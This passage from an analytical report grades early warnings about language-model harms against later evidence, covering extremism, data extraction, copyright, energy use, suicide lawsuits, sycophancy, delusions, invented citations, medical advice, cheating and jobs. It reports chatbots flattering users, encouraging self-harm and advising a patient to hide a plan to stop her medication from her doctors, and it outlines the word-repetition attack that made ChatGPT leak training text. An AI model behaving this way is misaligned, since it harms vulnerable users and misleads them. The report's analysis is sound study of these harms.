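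The best evidence that chatbots have helped extremists comes from Nigeria. According to ICCT, Boko Haram militants told Cambridge University researchers that they used chatbots a lot, including to make their explosive devices more powerful. If that is accurate, chatbots have given real help to people who already build bombs, but the militants may be exaggerating or misjudging what helped them. Safeguards remain patchy in any case. When Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, a third of the models gave answers the group considered helpful to an attacker.

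### Extracting training data from GPT-2

In a December 2020 experiment on extracting training data, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages. They picked 1,800 that the model predicted suspiciously well, for example given how little an ordinary file-compression program could shrink them. They checked these against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. About a third, 604, contained memorised text. Some of it was harmless, such as software licences, but one passage gave a person's name, email address, phone number and street address.

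*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* presented this mainly as a privacy problem. GPT-2 had learned from public web pages, so the passages weren't secret, but the same attack on a model trained on private emails would be much worse. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT also had this problem. Asking it to repeat a single word forever could make it stop repeating the word and output training text instead. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages.

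Copyright also came up early. *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?*, a blog post published that December by several of the people who wrote the 2020 paper, reported that GPT-3 could recite about a page of a Harry Potter novel. In a consultation that opened in 2019, OpenAI told the US Patent and Trademark Office that training on copyrighted works was fair use, meaning a use that needs no permission. Jack Clark worked on that submission and on four of the five early documents, yet none of the 24 claims mentions copyright. OpenAI seems to have regarded copyright as a legal question for the company, separate from the harm its models might do to others.

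### Copyright rulings and the $1.5 billion settlement

Copyright has had far larger financial consequences than privacy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. No comparable payment appears to have gone to people whose personal details a model had memorised.

But Anthropic made that payment because of how it got the books, not because of memorisation. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of millions of pirated copies was not. The authors who sued hadn't complained that Claude reproduced their work for its users. Nobody could have discovered how the books were obtained by extracting text from a model.

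Two other rulings that year did turn partly on what the models could recite, and they went in opposite directions:

- In California, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against a group of authors. Experts had been unable to get more than about 50 words of any of their books out of Meta's model. He decided the case on the evidence those authors had presented, and thought other authors might well win by showing that AI-written books damaged their sales.
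- In Munich, a court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts brought the lyrics out of ChatGPT nearly intact, and the court held that a model which has memorised a text contains a copy of it.

The Munich case is the closest match to the 2020 experiment, although it involved songwriters rather than a person whose phone number leaked. The attack behind the harm that Carlini and colleagues had in mind works, but it has few known victims. The most expensive result of training on other people's text came in a dispute that had little to do with the extraction research.

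### From a few cents to a power grid

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (David Patterson and colleagues, 2021) estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, about what 120 American homes use in a year. OpenAI put the electricity needed to use the model at 0.4 kilowatt-hours for 100 pages, or 4 watt-hours a page, enough to run a small LED bulb for about half an hour.

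Small amounts add up with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The calculation is

energy per year = users × pages per week × 52 × energy per page

| Pages per user per week | Energy per year | Compared with training GPT-3 once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 terawatt-hours | About 190 times |
| 10 | 2.5 terawatt-hours | About 1,900 times |
| 100 | 25 terawatt-hours | About 19,000 times |

(A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.)

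In the middle row, each person uses about two kilowatt-hours a year, which costs perhaps 35 cents, but the total for all users would supply more than 200,000 American homes. Even in the first row, two days of use takes more energy than training the model did.

The table only illustrates how the total grows, because the energy per page has changed since 2020. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, less than a tenth of the GPT-3 figure for a page. He didn't explain how OpenAI had calculated the 0.34 figure. Models that reason at length or work as agents can also produce many pages that the user never reads.

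Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). Most of that wasn't for AI. The agency expected the total to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

Data centres account for 1.5% of global electricity demand, but they cluster in a few places, and people there pay for the extra demand. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when needed. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the auction cost for 2025–26, or about $140 per resident, although businesses pay part of it. The estimate covers every kind of data centre, so the increase can't be attributed to language models alone, and some of the demand was only a forecast.

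### Grades for the four claims

Claim 21 had to come true by May 2025. The other three described things that the documents said were already true.

| No. | Claim | Grade | Deciding evidence | How another grader could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | An attacker can recover training data by querying a model | Borne out | Carlini and others extracted planted and real secrets from small language models in research published in February 2018 | Little room, since the claim said only "in some cases" |
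| 17 | A fine-tuned model writes consistent extremist text | Borne out | The four Middlebury copies of GPT-2 kept to the vocabulary and themes of their sources | "Partly borne out", because matching vocabulary isn't the same as a consistent argument |
| 21 | Biased output entrenches stereotypes and demeans people | Cannot be judged | Audits find biased decisions about fictional people, but no source traces a loss to a real one | "Partly borne out", if a demeaning answer counts as a harm in itself |
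| 22 | Training large models takes a lot of energy | Borne out | The 1,287 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3 | "Cannot be judged", if a harm claim needs a victim and not just a large amount of electricity |

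## Harms that came from ordinary use

Some of the most serious harms linked to language models involved no attacker. Teenagers confided in chatbots and later killed themselves, and lawyers filed briefs that cited nonexistent court cases. None of the 24 claims describes either harm. To find such omissions, a grader has to start from the harms that occurred and search the five documents for each one.

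Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate attacks, so most of the coverage labels depend on OpenAI's documents from 2019 and 2020, which were not limited to such attacks.

### The lawsuits over suicides

Character.AI is an app where people design and talk to chatbot characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had grown attached to one of the characters. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. A federal judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of it proceed. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

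The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16. His parents' lawyers counted 213 times that he mentioned suicide in his conversations with ChatGPT, and 1,275 times that the chatbot did. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had stepped in. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide long before he used the chatbot, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a count of mentions doesn't separate encouragement from advice to call a helpline.

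Many more suits followed. On 13 and 14 October 2026 alone, eight state attorneys general and five groups of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe while it failed to discourage suicide, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Tech Justice Law (2026) brought one of the private suits, over the death of a 15-year-old. The states share the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints aren't eight independent investigations.

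A list of users who died by suicide can't show by itself that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. The World Health Organization's figures for 2021 work out at about 9 suicides per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 108,000 deaths among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Transcripts are better evidence, because a reader can see whether the chatbot discouraged someone from getting help. But even a damning transcript doesn't establish what that person would have done without the chatbot, which the companies dispute.

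### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, then adds "potential litigation related liabilities". Entertainment chatbots are expensive to run, and the company had trouble earning enough from them. The lawsuits probably weakened a business that was already struggling. The bankruptcy is evidence that the claims were costly, but it doesn't show whether they were true.

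### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
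| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first two rows mostly measure how many troubled people use ChatGPT. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so some of ChatGPT's many users were bound to mention them. Only the third row measures a problem the chatbot might have created. All three figures are rough because OpenAI used software to find rare conversations, and even the clinicians it hired to judge responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

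The figures are more useful as a measure of how many people were exposed to possible harm. OpenAI reported that in tests, an updated model handled self-harm conversations as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But if 1% of the 1.2 million people got a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week.

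### Do chatbots make people lonely?

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may make people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with friends. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Both fit the result that Roy Perlis and colleagues reported in January 2026 from a survey of 20,847 American adults, in which people who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

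Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of 981 people (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot, such as text or an expressive voice, and a kind of conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation, though headlines often treated it as an experimental result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

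Experiments with a comparison group tend to favour the chatbots, at least in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. They measured feelings over minutes and days, whereas the lawsuits describe attachments that grew over months. A chatbot could well comfort most people for a week and still harm a few heavy users over a year. Nobody has run a trial long enough to find out, and such a trial would be hard to run ethically with the people most at risk.

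### How training on approval produces flattery

The claim that chatbots flatter their users has much firmer support, partly because the cause is well understood. A model fresh from predicting text isn't a polite assistant. Developers make it one by training it further on people's judgements:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).
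3. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score agreeable answers higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. The preference is mild, but reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward agreeable answers in every conversation. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined real preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that matching the user's existing views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

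On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

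A made-up example shows why a shift in reward weights can change behaviour abruptly. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and has a 0.6 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and has a 0.9 chance. Training rewards (1 − w) × quality + w × approval, where approval is the chance of a thumbs-up and w is its weight.

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery |
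|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The model learns to be honest when the weight is below 0.5 and to flatter when it is above 0.5. A developer who raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 might expect slightly friendlier answers but get a model that flatters users instead of being honest with them.

OpenAI's tests missed the model's flattery because they measured much the same thing as the training did. The update scored well on the usual evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the good results.

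There is good experimental evidence that flattery affects people. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better, so a company that trains its models on user ratings would be training them to flatter more.

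OpenAI's researchers had a small-scale warning about training models on human preferences in 2019. A version of GPT-2 trained on people's preferences between summaries learned mostly to copy sentences from the original text, because the raters were using copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The GPT-3 paper nonetheless lists learning from human preferences only as a promising direction for research. No early document connects this kind of training with models flattering or misleading users.

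### Delusional beliefs

A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything will also agree with people who are losing touch with reality. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Journalists and psychiatrists have described dozens of similar cases, often calling them "AI psychosis", which isn't a medical diagnosis.

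Two studies give some idea of the scale. In 2026, Danish psychiatrists reported that a search of nearly 54,000 patients' records had found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, including worse delusions. The search may have missed cases, because chatbot use appears in the records only if a doctor asked about it and wrote down the answer. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 had serious potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory. The study examined only the conversations, so it doesn't show whether anyone became ill.

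People have built delusions around radio and television too, so some of these patients would probably have had delusions about something else anyway. But a chatbot, unlike a television, can answer a person with new arguments for a belief at any hour, and the experiments on flattery make it plausible that this strengthens the belief. How often this leads a vulnerable person to need treatment is unknown.

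### Invented court cases

In 2023 a New York judge, Kevin Castel, punished two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A legal citation has a rigid form, with two names, a volume and a page number, so a language model can produce a convincing one whether or not the case exists.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about legal filings that contain AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About 60% date from 2026, but the quarterly number fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had only 117 so far, which probably exaggerates the decline because cases take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models. He started the database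 to find out whether the problem was real, and has concluded that there aren't that many cases.

That seems right as a share of all litigation, since American state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year. But the database misses fakes that nobody noticed or that a court handled without a written decision. The UK tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee also includes suspected cases, and it recently reached 100 cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

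Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people caught were representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer. They are also the least able to check a citation. Paying for a specialist tool reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test in which legal research products that look up real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. A better model may replace an invented case with an error that is harder to catch, such as a real case that doesn't support the argument.

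OpenAI warned in the documentation it published with GPT-2 in 2019 that such models can't tell fact from fiction, and said it didn't support uses where the text had to be true. That documentation was advice to developers and isn't one of the five documents. The five discuss false text as a way to deceive readers deliberately, and none covers a user who asks an honest question and believes a false answer. Solaiman and colleagues came close when they reported that readers explained away mistakes in GPT-2's stories, but they applied the finding to propaganda.

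### Medical advice

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for coming off her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claim yet. Doctors in Seattle described a less serious case in a medical journal in 2025. A 60-year-old man spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after replacing the salt in his diet with sodium bromide. He said he did this after consulting ChatGPT, but his doctors never saw the conversation and couldn't check what it had told him.

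A randomised trial suggests that when people consult a language model about their health, the exchange between them is a bigger weakness than the model's medical knowledge. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where they should seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. They left out symptoms or picked the wrong one of several suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and later ones ask better questions, so the gap may have shrunk.

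Models can also prevent medical errors. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an OpenAI-based assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic mistakes than those without it. These clinicians were trained to describe the patient and judge the advice, while the people in the Oxford trial had to do both for themselves. The 2019 release report by Solaiman and colleagues mentioned medicine only in its footnote about bias.

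### Cheating and false accusations

The GPT-3 paper lists "fraudulent academic essay writing" as a misuse but doesn't discuss it further. It soon became one of the most common misuses. In a survey of 1,041 British undergraduates that the Higher Education Policy Institute published in February 2025, 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most used it to explain ideas or summarise articles, but 18% had put text from a chatbot directly into their work.

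Universities catch very few of the students who cheat with AI. The Guardian asked British universities for their records and found nearly 7,000 proven cases in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students. The survey's 18% is about 35 times that rate, although the two figures cover different years and some courses allow the use of AI that the survey counted. In a test at the University of Reading, researchers secretly submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 for 33 invented students. Markers failed to detect 94% of the AI answers and, on average, gave them higher grades than real students got.

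A rise in cheating with AI doesn't necessarily mean that students cheat more overall. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford surveyed several American high schools before ChatGPT came out and again in 2023. The share of students who admitted to some kind of cheating hardly changed, at 60% to 70%. At first, ChatGPT seems mostly to have replaced copying from friends or websites. It is less clear whether that lasted, since the tools got much better and nearly every student now uses them.

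Detection software then caused harm too. OpenAI had warned that its GPT-2 detector wasn't reliable enough to use alone, and the warning also applied to the products that schools bought. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because detectors look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary.

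Vanderbilt University turned off its AI detector in 2023. It calculated that at the supplier's stated false alarm rate of 1%, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 750 papers the year before. The Australian Catholic University took longer to turn its detector off. It recorded almost 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and later dismissed around a quarter of all cases. Some students waited months to be cleared, and the ABC reported that one nurse lost job opportunities while her results were withheld. Solaiman and colleagues had mentioned the trade-off between false alarms and missed AI text in 2019, but only as a problem for online platforms.

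### Floods of submissions

Writing used to take effort, which gave some protection to institutions that read whatever people send them. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking stories after banning more than 500 people in three weeks, mostly for machine-written work. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program that transfers data for much of the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because too many of them confidently described flaws that didn't exist.

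Scientific publishing had the same problem. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where physicists and computer scientists post papers before review, limited each person to two submissions a month. It explained in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. The limit was unlikely to stop the rise, since few researchers post more than two papers a month and co-authors can take turns to submit.

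Some of the extra papers are good, and researchers who struggle with English can now write them more easily. The added work falls on moderators and reviewers, whose numbers haven't doubled. The 2018 report described attackers hiding useful information in floods of text, but the people who swamped Clarkesworld and arXiv mostly wanted to be published.

The GPT-3 paper warned of "abuse of legal and governmental processes", which covers deliberately flooding courts and government agencies with generated text. In October 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, had already used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received, then told the agency and withdrew them. The first suspicious case outside research came in June 2025, when the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area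 received over 20,000 comments against a rule on gas appliances through a platform that advertises its use of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, some of the supposed senders whom staff contacted knew nothing about the comments. It isn't clear how many of the comments a model wrote.

### Jobs

The 2018 report mentioned mass unemployment but left the subject to others. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had already estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Automation had not eliminated jobs on anything like that scale by early 2026, but there were signs of trouble for young workers.

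| Study | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) | American payroll records | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell 13% relative to less exposed ones |
| Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations | No effect on pay or hours, with effects above 1% ruled out |
| Yale Budget Lab (2025) | American household surveys | No clear disruption 33 months after ChatGPT |
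| Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) | American household surveys | No rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but weak signs that firms hire fewer young ones |
| Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) | Executives at almost 6,000 firms in four countries | More than 80% had seen no effect on jobs or productivity in three years |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of all jobs, and a quarter of those are in the most exposed occupations. A 13% fall in employment in that group would remove 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.13, or about 0.26%, of all jobs. A computer science graduate would notice the fall, but it would barely show up in national figures.

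It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back just as ChatGPT appeared. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to remove the effects of such company-wide cuts by comparing workers within the same company. The gap remained, and older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. This is fairly good evidence that AI was the cause, though a company short of money may also stop hiring beginners first. The Danish result is more precise, but it mostly covers people who already had jobs, so it is weak evidence about those who never got hired.

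Freelancers had less protection. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that after ChatGPT came out, writers and others in exposed work on Upwork got 2% fewer jobs per month and earned 5.2% less. All of this evidence predates the much more capable models of late 2026, so the null results are a poor guide to what happens next.

### Earlier warnings about misplaced trust

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had seen the danger in conversation with computers by 1966, when he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords and turned the user's statements into questions without understanding them. For example, it might respond to "I am unhappy" by asking how long the user had been unhappy. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA showed how easily a program creates an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgement worth believing, and that "a certain danger lurks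 there."

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the chatbot ELIZA, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In a 1976 book he described his shock that a short session with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant the belief that the program understood them, not psychosis, but he did identify both users' attachment to the program and their misplaced trust in it. He objected strongly when psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients.

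*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described the same risk in language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that people can't help reading fluent text as if someone meant it and could answer for it, though a language model has no such intention. One of their examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as a call to attack. The paper clearly forecast the invented court cases, or at least why lawyers would believe them. It doesn't discuss companionship or suicide.

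Hugging Face also deserves some credit. Solaiman and colleagues noted that the company published information about the limitations of chatbots along with a conversational model in 2019. Such a warning is a sensible response to misplaced trust, though it is not a prediction of any particular harm.

The most specific warning came from Nabla, a French health company that tested GPT-3 as a medical assistant in October 2020 and published the results that year. When a mock patient asked whether to commit suicide, the model encouraged it, which is the same failure the lawsuits later alleged. Nabla concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready for medical work and noted that OpenAI's own guidelines advised against using it for medical advice.

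### Grades and coverage labels

Claims 18 and 19 both come from the GPT-3 paper and had to come true by May 2025.

| No. | Claim | Grade | Deciding evidence | How another grader could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | People abuse legal and government processes with generated text | Partly borne out | Courts punished lawyers for invented cases from 2023, but most of the filings look careless, not deliberate | "Borne out", because Judge Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith |
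| 19 | People cheat with generated academic essays | Borne out | Nearly 7,000 proven cases at British universities in 2023–24 | Little room |

A harm is labeled *excluded by scope* only if the 2018 report named it as out of scope. The report also excluded unintended harm in general, and counting that exclusion would change most of the "absent" labels below to *excluded by scope*.

| Harm | Label | Closest passage in the five documents |
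|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Absent | One clause on the limitations of chatbots, with no mention of attachment |
| Chatbots that encourage self-harm | Absent | None |
| Flattery that reinforces delusions | Absent | The GPT-3 paper recommends learning from human preferences |
| Invented court cases that users believe | Absent | Readers explained away GPT-2's mistakes |
| Dangerous medical advice | Mentioned in passing | The footnote on medicine, although it is about bias |
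| Cheating with generated essays | Mentioned in passing | One item in a list |
| Students falsely accused by detectors | Absent | False alarms, as a problem for online platforms |
| Abuse of legal and government processes | Mentioned in passing | One item in the same list |
| Floods of submissions from ordinary users | Absent | Floods as a deliberate attack, which a lenient grader could count as foreseen |
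| Fewer jobs for young workers | Excluded by scope | Mass unemployment, left to others |

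## The overall score and the pattern of errors

None of the 24 claims failed outright. Twelve came true on time, two came true late and seven came true in part, while the evidence can't settle the other three. But the early documents foresaw only about a quarter of the harms that occurred.

### All 24 claims

The last column gives the grade that another reasonable grader might choose instead.

| No. | Claim | Type | Grade | Alternative |
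|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tailored phishing gains on generic phishing | Adoption | Cannot be judged | Partly |
| 2 | Chatbots win victims' trust | Adoption | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| 3 | Criminals and states automate hacking | Adoption | Borne out late | Borne out |
| 4 | Swing voters get personalised disinformation | Adoption | Partly borne out | Not borne out |
| 5 | Floods of content bury real information | Harm | Cannot be judged | Partly |
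| 6 | States automate surveillance and suppress dissent | Harm | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| 7 | Attackers can recover training data | Capability | Borne out | – |
| 8 | People generate misleading news | Adoption | Borne out | – |
| 9 | People impersonate others online | Adoption | Borne out late | Borne out |
| 10 | People automate abusive or faked posts | Adoption | Borne out | Late |
| 11 | People automate spam and phishing | Adoption | Borne out | Late |
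| 12 | Generated media make disinformation cheaper | Capability | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| 13 | Less skilled misusers are no immediate threat | Adoption | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| 14 | Easy interfaces let unskilled people misuse models | Adoption | Borne out | – |
| 15 | Using a model takes less skill | Capability | Borne out | – |
| 16 | Machine-written text gets harder to recognise | Capability | Borne out | Partly |
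| 17 | A fine-tuned model writes extremist text | Capability | Borne out | Partly |
| 18 | People abuse legal and government processes | Adoption | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| 19 | Students cheat with generated essays | Adoption | Borne out | – |
| 20 | Malicious groups take interest as models improve | Adoption | Borne out | Cannot be judged |
| 21 | Biased output entrenches stereotypes | Harm | Cannot be judged | Partly |
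| 22 | Training large models takes a lot of energy | Harm | Borne out | Cannot be judged |
| 23 | Unskilled people attack with generated code | Adoption | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| 24 | Criminals sell AI-enabled services | Adoption | Borne out | Partly |

Of the 21 claims that can be judged, 14 came true, a hit rate of 67%. The other seven came partly true, and counting them as hits raises the rate to 100%.

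The low figure depends heavily on the grader. If every doubtful grade changes to whichever option lowers the figure, nine of 22 claims (41%) came true. If every doubtful grade changes in the authors' favour, 20 of 21 (95%) did. That range is too wide to support a statement like "the early warnings were two-thirds right".

The finding that no claim failed outright is more reliable, since claim 4 is the only one that could instead be graded "not borne out". But it is weak evidence of foresight, because an adoption claim needs only a few documented cases to be borne out. With more than a billion people using chatbots, a few of them will try almost anything an expert can think of. The grading rules also partly explain the lack of failures, because a claim that nobody could check counts as unjudged, not wrong.

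The three types of claim did not do equally well:

| Type | Came true | Partly | Cannot be judged | Low hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Adoption (15) | 9 | 5 | 1 | 64% |
| Harm (4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The only harm claim that fully came true was about the energy used in training, and it was already true when OpenAI made it. None of the predictions of future harm has fully come true.

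The more firmly worded claims came true more often. Nine of the 11 claims with medium or strong wording came true, compared with five of the 10 with weak wording. The numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in seven. Several of the firmer claims also described things that were already happening.

### Nineteen harms and who foresaw them

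Measuring recall requires a list of harms that occurred. The list below leaves out biased hiring, because no one has traced a loss to a real applicant, and the Binance theft, because people dispute what part AI played in it. Several rows rest on allegations that no court has decided.

The weights are a rough scale of severity. A harm has a weight of 1 if it wasted work or caused a small loss per person, 3 if it caused lasting distress or a serious loss of money, work or privacy, and 9 if it caused death, serious injury or serious illness.

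| Harm | Deliberate misuse? | Coverage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence campaigns | Yes | Foreseen | 1 |
| Spam and phishing | Yes | Foreseen | 3 |
| Impersonation and long-running scams | Yes | Foreseen | 3 |
| Automated break-ins and extortion | Yes | Foreseen | 3 |
| State surveillance of critics and minorities | Yes | Foreseen | 3 |
| Cheating with generated essays | Yes | Mentioned in passing | 1 |
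| Abuse of legal and government processes | Yes | Mentioned in passing | 1 |
| Help with planning violent attacks | Yes | Absent | 9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | No | Mentioned in passing | 9 |
| Higher electricity costs near data centres | No | Mentioned in passing | 1 |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | No | Absent | 3 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | No | Absent | 9 |
| Flattery that reinforces delusions | No | Absent | 9 |
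| Invented court cases that users believe | No | Absent | 1 |
| Students falsely accused by detectors | No | Absent | 3 |
| Floods of submissions from ordinary users | No | Absent | 1 |
| Copying of authors' books and lyrics | No | Absent | 3 |
| Attacks that nobody told the model to make | No | Absent | 3 |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | No | Excluded by scope | 3 |

(The break-in at Hugging Face counts as absent here, under the same rule as the other unintended harms, although the 2018 report's general exclusion covered it.)

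Five of the 19 harms count as foreseen in the documents, so recall is 26%. Leaving out the excluded row, to be fair to the authors, raises recall to 28%. Also counting harms mentioned only in passing gives nine of 19, or 47%.

Weighting by severity makes the record look worse. The five foreseen harms have a combined weight of 13 out of 69, or 19%. Much of that result comes from the four rows with a weight of 9, where it is hard to show that a chatbot caused the death or injury. Cutting those four weights to 3 raises the figure to 29%. If spam and scams then get a 9 each, on the grounds that losing one's savings can ruin a life, it rises to 44%. It reaches 58% if all five foreseen harms get a 9 and nothing else gets more than 3, but a 9 for influence campaigns would be hard to defend. The hit rate has no weighted version, because most of the claims didn't include how much damage would follow.

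Doubtful labels affect the score less. A lenient grader might count floods and electricity costs as foreseen, which gives seven of 19, or 37%. A harsh one might drop surveillance because it has no proven victim, and refuse credit for hacking because the 2018 report was about other kinds of AI. That leaves three of 18, or 17%.

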